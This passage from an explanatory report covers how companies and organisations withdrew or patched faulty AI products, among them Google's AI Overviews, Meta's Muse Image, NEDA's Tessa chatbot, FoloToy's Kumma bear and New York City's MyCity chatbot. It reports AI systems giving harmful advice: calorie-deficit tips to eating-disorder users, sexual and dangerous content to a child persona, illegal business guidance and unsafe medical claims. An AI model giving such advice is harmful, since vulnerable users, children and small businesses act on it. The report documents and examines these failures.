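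AppleInsider objected that the researchers had used developer tools and deliberately written vague test messages. The 15% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many news alerts are false. It does suggest that Apple's model still fills gaps in vague text with guesses, which is close to what happened with Mangione. The labels have lasted longer than the suspension did. Accuracy has probably improved, but the improvement has not been measured.

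### Instagram's photo tool and a day of fake satellite pictures

Google and Apple both withdrew something that had malfunctioned. Meta's tool worked as designed, and people objected to the design.

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its assistant, Meta AI. Users could type the @-name of a public Instagram account into a request, and Meta AI would "build a visual" from that account's public photos, in the words of a help page quoted by CyberInsider. Meta had opted in every adult with a public account. To opt out, people had to turn off reuse for both posts and reels in a menu called "Sharing and reuse". Meta didn't tell people when somebody used their pictures.

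Privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives protested within days. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described the dispute as being over whether a company should ask before using someone's face or leave it to that person to opt out. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, according to Fstoppers' *'Missed the Mark'*. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* retold the story of a reporter who tried the tool on a colleague, who didn't know about it until the reporter told her.

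Withdrawing consent also did not remove images the system had already generated, according to the OECD monitor's entry dated 8 July.

Meta removed the tagging tool on the afternoon of 10 July. Stan (2026) writes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that the tool lasted a week, but the times on Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) show that Meta removed it less than 77 hours after launch. Meta added a note to the top of the launch post and edited the tool out of the text below, but made no separate announcement. In the note, Meta said it had wanted to offer a creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content, and that the feature "missed the mark". Raghavan had used the same phrase about Gemini two years earlier.

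Meta and its critics disagree about what counts as control. People had control in the sense that a switch existed, but anyone who had never heard of the tool had no reason to look for the switch and received no notice that would have prompted them to.

Nothing in Instagram's photo tool was broken, so Meta didn't need to fix it before bringing it back. Meta could have met the main objection by keeping the tool and asking people for permission first, though the tool would be much less fun if most accounts were unavailable. It dropped the tool instead. Reuters reported in Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta was "discontinuing" it, and the company's note doesn't mention bringing it back.

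The withdrawal was also narrow. Meta kept the Muse Image model and its plan to offer it to advertisers within weeks, as PPC Land pointed out. The law firm CMS observed in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the technology wasn't especially new. Muse Image still edits and blends photos that users supply, so someone can presumably save a stranger's picture and upload it. That takes more effort than typing a name, and Meta no longer fetches the photo. In its note, Meta didn't mention the images people made in the three days the tool was available.

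Google withdrew a feature even faster at the end of the same month. On Thursday 30 July it added a "create image" button to Google Earth, which let users describe what they wanted to see at a chosen place. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, Google intended it for uses such as showing Pompeii before the eruption. That night Henk van Ess, who researches events using publicly available material, used it to create images of refugees near the Mexican border and of a nuclear plant in Iran, and 404 Media's *Google Earth's New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* spread the story.

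Google replied the same day that it blocked harmful topics and that every picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that other Google tools can detect. The watermark only helps people who check for it, and most people who scroll past a screenshot don't. Van Ess had also asked for a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and said that the tool refused nothing, which contradicts Google's claim about harmful topics. NPR's reporter easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of the US Capitol under floodwater (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

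On Friday Google removed the button, citing screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. A week later, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) treated the removal as permanent, but Google had said it was suspending the feature "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". Those guardrails would have to distinguish a harmless depiction of a flood from a harmful one, which is difficult when an architect and a propagandist can type the same request.

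As with Instagram, the company mostly removed a convenience, since people could make similar images without the feature by taking an extra step. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that fake pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain, apparently made from Google Earth images with Google's AI, had circulated earlier in the year.

### Why these features went quickly, and why Apple took longer

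| Feature | Failure widely public | First change | Prospect of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people | By 21 February 2024 | 22 February 2024 | Return announced 28 August 2024 |
| Apple's news summaries | 13 December 2024 | 16 January 2025, in beta | Returned September 2025 |
| Instagram photo tagging | 7 to 10 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | None mentioned by Meta |
| Google Earth's image tool | 30 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Implied by Google, without a date |

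All four features were new, so few people had come to rely on them. The companies could also remove each one without changing much else. Gemini still drew dragons and landscapes, iPhones still summarised text messages, and Muse Image stopped accepting only one kind of request. Raghavan took care to tell readers that Gemini was separate from Search, the product that mattered most to Google's business.

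Little revenue depended directly on the removed features, because none of the companies sold them separately. Meta kept the part of Muse Image that it intended for advertisers, and Google let subscribers generate pictures of people again before other users. These choices are consistent with the idea that companies are most willing to withdraw features nobody pays for, though they don't prove that revenue drove the decisions.

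The failures were also easy to show. Anyone could type a request into Gemini or Google Earth, get a similar picture and post it, so a reporter could confirm the story in minutes. Instagram fits this pattern less well, because a picture made from a stranger's photos may look innocent. A screenshot of the settings page was better evidence, since it showed users that Meta had already opted them in.

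All four of these features were withdrawn, but companies must have left plenty of other new, free and embarrassing features running. The traits these four share help explain why they were removed, without showing that the next such feature will be removed too.

Apple's summaries share most of these traits but still lasted five weeks, partly for technical reasons. The model runs on the phone itself, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains, and Apple made the change through a software update, whereas Google and Meta could alter services they run themselves. That explains the wait between the beta of 16 January and the general release, but not the month before the beta.

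The errors were also harder to reproduce. An outsider couldn't make an iPhone reproduce the Mangione alert, because the summary depended on which notifications had accumulated on a particular phone at the time. The BBC couldn't independently verify the Netanyahu screenshot. Each false alert could seem like an isolated error until there were enough of them, so the two on 3 January and Fowler's on 15 January probably did more than the original complaint to show that the problem was recurring.

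Apple also had more pride at stake. It had centred its advertising for the latest iPhones on Apple Intelligence, so the summaries helped to sell phones even though nobody paid for them separately. In its analysis, the BBC described the suspension as a rare U-turn by a company that often doesn't respond to criticism.

Google and Apple both tried milder responses before withdrawing their features. Google promised better pictures before it paused Gemini, and it pointed to its watermark before it pulled the Google Earth tool, but each response lasted only a day or so. Apple took 34 days. It gave the BBC no answer for the first 24, and its milder response, a label, lasted the other ten. Christmas may have contributed to the initial delay, but the iPhone's design did not.

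## Google's AI Overviews: fixing individual answers while the feature grows

Google paused Gemini's pictures of people about a day after the outcry in February 2024. Three months later, users shared screenshots of AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above the links in many Google searches, recommending eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. This time Google left the feature on. In January 2026, The Guardian caused a second scandal by publishing examples of bad medical advice from AI Overviews. Google removed some answers after each scandal, and between the two it expanded the feature from 7 countries to 229.

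### How web pages become an answer

For each search, an automatic system first decides whether to show an Overview at all. According to Google's disclosures, summarised in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the system looks for searches where a summary would add something and where it has high confidence in the quality, and it limits Overviews on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing subjects. Google doesn't publish the thresholds. If the search qualifies, Google's ranking systems find relevant pages and a custom version of the Gemini model writes a summary of them with links, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

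Google chose this design partly to stop the model from making things up, but it also means that a bad page can produce a bad answer. Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*, published on 30 May 2024, explains the answer about eating rocks. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web pages took the question seriously, a situation known as a data void. One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a maker of geological software had republished on its site. The Overview repeated the joke and linked to that page. The advice about glue came from a sarcastic or trolling post on a discussion forum.

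The model presented jokes from its sources as serious advice. Comparing the answers with those sources would not have exposed the problem, because the sources did recommend rocks and glue.

Google wrote that Overviews show only information backed up by "top web results", but later research casts some doubt on this. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the model sometimes writes an answer from what it learned in training and that the links come afterwards. They could not test this because only Google can see what text the model receives.

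### Google's reply of 30 May 2024

Google began the wide release of AI Overviews on 14 May, and the mistakes went viral roughly a week later, according to 9to5Google's *Google seems to be showing AI Overviews much less frequently, data suggests*. Google replied on 30 May, a little over a week after that. It blamed the mistakes on misread queries, misread language on web pages, and a shortage of good information on some subjects. It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, and that Overviews about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant, for example, had never appeared.

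Google said it had already made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical searches, which should get no Overview, and limits on the use of satire and humour. It said it had also cut back on user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers where that content could mislead. It had restricted Overviews for searches where they were not proving helpful, and added further restrictions for health searches.

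These changes count as patches, and several of them work by showing no summary. That is a sensible way to avoid a bad answer, but it doesn't improve the remaining answers. Google stressed that it looks for updates that help with broad sets of queries rather than simply "fix" them one by one. It also mentioned "established processes" for removing responses that break its policies, so it could use both methods. It published no before-and-after figures for any of these changes.

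The only precise number in the reply was for content policy violations, which Google had found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. A violation means that an Overview is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so the number leaves out ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong year for a battle. It also covers only the violations Google found. Because it counts unique queries, an answer that breaks the policy counts once even if a million people ask the same question.

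Google also wrote that in its tests Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short web page excerpts it has long shown at the top of results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the two on 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found them inconsistent with each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared on the same page. The two features could still be equally accurate, but if every inconsistency were a contradiction, at least one answer in each inconsistent pair would be wrong, and the features' average error rate on pages showing both would be at least 16%. Some inconsistencies were probably differences of emphasis, which would make that minimum lower.

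### Fewer Overviews, then many more

Overviews became rarer after the scandal. BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, found them on about 15% of searches in data published in June 2024, compared with 40 to 50% when Google first rolled them out, as 9to5Google reported. The 84% starting point given in some reports came from the earlier opt-in trial and included summaries that users had to open themselves.

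The publicized errors can't explain the whole decline in AI Overviews. BrightEdge (2024) found that Google was already cutting back a month before the May launch and the errors that followed. The cuts continued through June, when the share of searches showing AI Overviews in its data fell from 11% to 7%. The errors may have sped up the reduction.

Google also cut Overviews less in healthcare, where mistakes are most dangerous, than in restaurants or travel. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* broke the BrightEdge figures down by industry. Between January and May, Overviews fell from 36% of restaurant searches and 30% of travel searches to under 1% of each. In healthcare they fell from 76% to 63%, and healthcare remained the category where they appeared most often.

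Google then expanded the feature. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025, so changes in what people search for can't explain their results. In the United States, the share of searches that produced an Overview rose from 42% to 67%. For searches about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. Google had evidently been limiting Overviews on Covid and then stopped. Aral and colleagues connect this with President Trump's executive order against government pressure on online speech, and write that the change happened "almost overnight". But they ran only one round of searches each year, so they can't date the change or show what caused it. They also found that only half of the Covid answers came with sources, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects.

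More recent measurements appear to contradict each other because the researchers used different kinds of queries. Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending on Google in March and April 2026, about half of them about sport. Agnoli and colleagues used full questions about health problems.

| Measurement | Searches | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| BrightEdge, June 2024 | Its own tracked queries | 11%, falling to 7% |
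| Aral and colleagues, 2024 | 12,000 mixed queries, US results | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues, 2025 | The same queries | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | 96.4% |

Much of the difference comes from how the queries were worded. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions but for only 9.5% of the others. The spring 2026 figure therefore does not show that Google had become as cautious as it was in June 2024. Only the two rounds run by Aral and colleagues are directly comparable, and they show growth in every category of search.

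### The health answers of January 2026

The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) dates the exposure of the health answers to 2 January 2026. The Guardian had shown Overviews to medical experts and charities. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said that doctors normally recommend the opposite and that following the advice could make patients more likely to die.

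Other examples came from searches for the normal range of liver tests, which returned "masses of numbers" with little context and no allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. In eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust said that the bold type made it easy to miss that the ranges might not apply to the reader. The Overviews also failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, so a patient could read a correct number, feel reassured and skip an appointment.

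Google first replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google later said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". That may well be true of the liver numbers, but it doesn't answer the charity's complaint about what the Overviews left out.

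On Sunday 11 January, nine days after exposure, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for two searches, one asking for the normal range for liver blood tests and the other for liver function tests. Neither search produced an Overview when a reporter tried them that Tuesday for Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google would not comment on individual removals, so the exact day is unknown, but the change took at most nine days. Reports of the removals name only liver-test searches, not the pancreatic cancer search. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had acted on specific phrases, not on health searches as a whole.

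The Guardian then found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced Overviews. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that independent checks several hours after the article appeared found no Overviews for any of the variations tried. Google may have widened the block after the Guardian reported the gap.

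It may also have been chance, because the same search doesn't produce an Overview every time. The AI company Oumi, which tested the feature for The New York Times, had to repeat searches several times when no Overview appeared. A few checks on one afternoon aren't enough to show whether Google had blocked the subject or only the phrases. Users who got no Overview could still get an AI answer by clicking through to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search.

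### How accurate Overviews were in 2026

Oumi's test is the best-known measurement of Overviews' accuracy. Search Engine Land reported that it covered 4,326 searches and that Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 in between. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers for testing models. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each Overview with the known answer, and its own model to check whether the linked pages supported each claim.

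The Overviews were correct more often than their sources fully supported them. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that only 39% of 1,609 Overviews from the February round were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the sources did not support. Such a claim can still be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the links.

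Support for the answers also seemed to get worse as accuracy improved. With the new model, the share of correct answers that could not be verified rose from about 42% to 60%. The Decoder reported this rise as 37% to 56%, but those percentages are shares of all answers, not only the correct ones. The comparison rests on just 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both rounds.

Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and fact-checked answers. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets, which suggests that the faulty answers matter little. The first objection is stronger, because people mostly search for easier things than the questions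 in SimpleQA, so the 9% error rate may be too high for ordinary searches. The figure also can't be applied to medical advice, where questions seldom have one-line answers.

In the most recent of these studies, Agnoli and colleagues searched Google with 3,611 English-language medical questions between 16 and 18 September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 mark the AI Overviews. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In a check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

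The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of the answers were false. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of Overviews told the reader to seek care with appropriate urgency.

More worryingly, about 460 Overviews made a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim that the doctors had said a good answer should avoid. That is 13% of all the Overviews marked, and 22.2% of the 2,065 for which the doctors had named such a claim. The marking scheme was hard on Overviews in one respect, because it was written with somewhat longer chatbot replies in mind. The questions were also much longer than most searches, but the main conclusions held for the shorter ones alone.

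Xu and colleagues reported better results for health Overviews. They broke 7,491 Overviews on all subjects into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them. Health had the highest support of any category, at 94.8% of claims. Agnoli and colleagues found only 56.7% support for their health questions, even after correcting for a checking program that was too strict. Xu and colleagues had just 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches, and used a different checking model. Much of the gap is probably due to their questions being simpler, since support in the September study fell as questions became more complex.

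Neither figure measures whether an answer is true. The rocks answer would have passed both checks, because the page it cited supported it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and its score under the doctors' marking scheme.

### A small error rate and 13.7 billion searches

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Think with Google, or about 13.7 billion a day. At Oumi's 9% error rate, that would be about 1.2 billion wrong answers a day, or 51 million an hour, which matches the "tens of millions" an hour in Search Engine Land's report. But that calculation assumes that every search shows an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion wrong answers a year, which fits an Overview on half of searches.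 Using the share of searches with an Overview that Xu and colleagues measured would give an even lower number.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Overviews a day | Wrong at a 9% error rate | Wrong at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.7 billion | 1.2 billion | 137 million |
| Half | 6.8 billion | 616 million | 68 million |
| 13.7% | 1.9 billion | 169 million | 19 million |

The lowest estimate in the table is 19 million wrong answers a day, based on an error rate one-ninth of the one Oumi found. Most of these errors would be trivial. Google would also need far fewer fixes than there are wrong answers, because removing one answer helps everyone who would have typed the same query. But Google could not find most of the errors by waiting for newspapers to send examples.

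Growth can also cancel out better accuracy. If Overviews appear on 42% of searches and 15% of them are wrong, 6.3 of every 100 searches produce a wrong answer. If the error rate falls to 9% while coverage rises to 67%, the number is 6.0. This is only an illustration, because it combines American coverage figures from Aral and colleagues with error rates from Oumi, and the two sources cover different periods and questions. But it shows how Google could truthfully report a large improvement in accuracy while users got nearly as many wrong answers as before.

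### Lasting effects of the two scandals

The clearest effect was on particular queries, such as the two liver searches, but there is some evidence of a broader one. In May 2024 Google promised to rely less on user-generated content. In spring 2026 Xu and colleagues found that forums, social networks and video sites supplied 14.2% of the links in Overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the same results pages. Reddit supplied less than 1%. These figures are consistent with Google having kept its promise, but nobody has comparable figures from before the glue answer. Agnoli and colleagues also cite a study of other subjects in which Overviews used more of this material than ordinary results did.

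Neither scandal led Google to cut back AI Overviews on health searches for long, and the share of Covid searches with an Overview rose from almost none to two-thirds. The gain in general reliability that Oumi measured came with a new Gemini model, which Google had reasons to build even without public exposure of errors. Exposure may have added to the pressure, but none of these measurements can separate its effect from that of ordinary product development.

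In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. The ruling gives Google a stronger reason to remove false statements when somebody complains, at least in Germany. But Google's commercial plans point towards more health content. By October it had extended advertising in AI Overviews and AI Mode to "certain pharmaceutical products", according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*.

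## Organisations that deploy someone else's model: an eating-disorder charity, New York City, Air Canada and a toy maker

Google builds both the search engine and the model behind AI Overviews, so it could improve the answers by switching to a newer model. A charity or city government usually can't do that with its chatbot, because it rents the model, and often the whole chatbot, from a supplier that can change the product, help repair it, or cut off access.

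An American eating-disorder charity switched off its chatbot about a day after a user published its dieting advice. A Singapore toy maker stopped selling a talking teddy bear, then resumed sales 11 days after the toy's failures became public. For 22 months, New York City kept a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Air Canada lost a small claim over its chatbot, which then seems to have disappeared from the airline's website.

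### Tessa and the upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa, operated by a company called Cass. Behavioural health researchers created Tessa in 2018 and wrote all of its answers in advance. One of them, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said in an interview carried by Peoria Public Radio (2023) that they knew AI "isn't ready for this population" and had designed Tessa so that it "couldn't go off the rails".

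NEDA was closing its human helpline, whose staff had voted to unionise, as CBS News reported, and planned for its chatbot, Tessa, to take over on 1 June 2023. On 29 May, the activist Sharon Maxwell made public the advice Tessa had given her, which included counting calories and aiming for a deficit of up to 1,000 a day. She wrote that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her own eating disorder.

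NEDA at first denied Maxwell's account. But the psychologist Alexis Conason also tried Tessa before the charity took it down, and posted screenshots with the same language about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss, according to Gizmodo. By 31 May, NEDA had taken Tessa offline "until further notice" pending an investigation, Fortune (2023) reported. Tessa was still offline when *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of abandoned systems, included a timeline of the case.

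NEDA's denial may well have been sincere. The charity also insisted that Tessa wasn't AI, which had been true of the chatbot the researchers built but was no longer true after Cass changed it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that no expert had written.

Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved" it, Michigan Public (2023) reported. These accounts could both be true, because a contract can give a supplier general permission to upgrade its software without the customer knowing that a particular upgrade replaces scripted answers with AI-generated ones. Both organisations apologised.

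Whoever is right about the contract, Cass removed the limit on what Tessa could say, which the researchers had relied on to keep it safe. A deployer that checks a chatbot only when it signs the contract will not notice a change like this unless the supplier announces it or a user complains.

NEDA switched Tessa off rather than going back to the scripted version, which would have been the obvious repair. The decision had a downside, because the helpline was due to close within days and Fortune found it unclear how NEDA would staff it. The extent of the harm Tessa had done was still unknown. NEDA said 2,500 people had used Tessa, but Maxwell pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many of them had received the same kind of advice.

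### Kumma and the supplier's ban

With Kumma, a teddy bear that talks to children, the model's supplier stepped in after the failure. FoloToy, the Singapore company that sells Kumma, lets customers choose the bear's language model in a web portal. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published test results for Kumma and three other AI toys.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, Kumma gave tips on kissing and, after persistent but simple prompting, detailed explanations of sexual fetishes. In one conversation it asked the user, supposedly a child, which fetish would be most fun to try. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that with a model from Mistral, another company, the toy explained where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. The researchers conceded that few children would bring up kinks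 with a teddy bear or ask an adult's follow-up questions. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* reports that they were surprised by how readily the toy kept adding explicit ideas of its own.

PIRG announced on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that it bans all developers using its models from endangering or sexualising minors, and that it monitors and enforces the ban. In this case PIRG, a consumer group, had done the monitoring. FoloToy also stopped selling Kumma, the teddy bear, and promised a safety audit of all its products.

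Halting sales protects only families who haven't bought the toy yet. Cutting off the model also affects the bears already in people's homes, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the toy can't answer without a model. Few manufacturers of an ordinary dangerous toy could disable every unit in a day.

But OpenAI could disable only its own models. The advice about knives and pills had come through Mistral, and a deployer with several suppliers can move its customers to another if one bans it. FoloToy's decision to stop sales, unlike the ban, applied whichever model the toy used.

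On Monday 24 November FoloToy announced that Kumma was on sale again. The company said it had spent a week on review and testing, strengthened its content moderation, and added safety rules through its cloud system. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that the news agency AFP found the bear for sale later that week.

FoloToy's portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, released that month, so OpenAI had apparently lifted the suspension. Neither company replied when Landymore asked. He suspected that the overhaul was largely a matter of replacing GPT-4o with the newer model. But Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still advertised toys "powered by GPT-4o". A better model may have fixed much of the problem, but if the website was accurate, children were again talking to the model that had explained the fetishes, now with new filters.

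Only a repeat of PIRG's tests could have shown which. The reports of Kumma's return instead relayed FoloToy's account of its new safeguards, and Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* presented the stronger protections as the company's claim. One week is enough time to switch models and tighten a filter, but very little time to find out how a toy behaves over months of rambling conversation with a four-year-old.

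OpenAI's ban produced a withdrawal faster than any regulator could have. It also let OpenAI decide when the withdrawal should end, and OpenAI did not publish what FoloToy had to prove to regain access. Losing its main model in late November, just before Christmas, gave the small toy company a strong reason to fix the product and an equally strong reason to declare it fixed.

### MyCity from March 2024 to February 2026

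Microsoft, which supplied the AI service behind New York City's chatbot, offered to help after the chatbot's failures became public. The city had launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to put municipal services on one website. The chatbot was supposed to give small-business owners trustworthy answers drawn from more than 2,000 city web pages.

On 29 March 2024 the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY published tests in which New York City's chatbot gave illegal advice. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* (Wilkins) quotes one of the answers about tips, which correctly describes the rules on reporting tips to the employer but then concludes that "therefore" the employer may keep some of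 them.

That answer shows a limit of Microsoft's planned fix. A spokesperson said the company was working with city employees to make sure that answers were accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation", according to Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*. But the chatbot had apparently found a relevant official rule and then drew a conclusion that the rule doesn't support. More or better documents would not necessarily prevent this.

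In a statement to Engadget (2024), the city's technology office first defended the chatbot as a clearly marked test product that had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Within four days of the exposure, the city had changed the chatbot's web page. An older note had warned of "incorrect, harmful or biased" content. In the new text, the city called the chatbot "a beta product", told users to check its answers against the links, and advised them not to treat them as legal or professional advice.

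On the outcome scale, this is a policy change that left the product unchanged. When The Markup's reporters asked the chatbot on 2 April whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered that they could (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024).

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that same day that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. He argued that technology develops by having its faults found in public use, and that only fearful people would run away from it. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible". Adams had a point about new technology in general, but the people testing this product were shopkeepers who thought they were getting official advice, and nobody had asked the workers and tenants whom that advice could affect.

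Reporters kept testing the chatbot that week. On Wednesday it told Offenhartz that an employer could fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. On Thursday it still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, a dollar too low. Allen (2024) reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that the city's technology office had promised to "significantly mitigate" the errors as early as the following week.

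Some answers differed from the published ones. Quartz asked the question about housing vouchers and got the right answer. The Markup twice repeated a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent and got two replies very different from the one he had posted. Either the city was already fixing the chatbot, or its answers were just inconsistent. A handful of questions can't show which, which is also why Adams's critics and defenders could both produce screenshots to support their side.

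The city eventually improved some of the chatbot's answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Then, in March 2025, a year after the exposure, the city expanded the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general by adding material from 311, the city's information line.

The best evidence of how well the repairs worked is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors checked whether the chatbot's earlier problems had gone away. When they asked about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it answered fully once they moved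 "kid" to the end. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the result.

Most of these failures are refusals, whereas those of 2024 were confident falsehoods. The shift is consistent with the narrower range of questions. It is an improvement, since a shopkeeper who gets no answer will look elsewhere, but it also made the chatbot much less useful. In a review of 48 questions it should have been able to answer, the chatbot failed to respond to 23, including one asking who the mayor was.

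The technology office and the auditors disagreed about nearly every number:

| Measure, summer 2025 | Technology office | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of the 70 ratings |

The two feedback figures probably describe the same complaints. Users asked a little over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 are 71% of the rated answers and a little over 2% of all questions. The office's lower figure wrongly counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. The Comptroller's higher figure is a better measure of opinion among people who gave a rating, but annoyed users are more likely to give one, so it can't be applied to everyone else.

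The accuracy figures differ because the office left some questions out of its total. It also excluded answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". If the Comptroller's range holds for a typical month of 1,100 questions, between 80 and 170 of them did not get an accurate answer.

The auditors recommended structured tests in which people deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. The office replied that it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. It also had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta, although a beta label normally means that a finished version is coming.

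The audit came out on 30 December 2025, and two days later Zohran Mamdani replaced Adams as mayor. On 28 January 2026, at a press conference about a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would cut it. The Markup reported on 30 January that the city had not yet set a date, and on 4 February that the chatbot was gone. The city therefore shut it down between those dates, at most 677 days after the exposure. The city put up a notice on the chatbot's page saying that the beta test had ended.

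Mamdani's stated reason was money. He said the chatbot was costing around half a million dollars, which is about 0.004% of the budget gap, and acknowledged that saving this amount would hardly help to close the gap. The figure is uncertain. The Markup cites reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone cost nearly $600,000, but it could not establish the running cost. The contracts would show this, but the new administration was still withholding them in March 2026, more than two years after NBC New York requested them, according to Hoodline's *Mamdani’s Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026).

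### Air Canada's refund

In March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, spoke on a panel about the city's chatbot and brought up a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger. "That can't happen to government," he said.

The passenger was Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told him that he could fly first and apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

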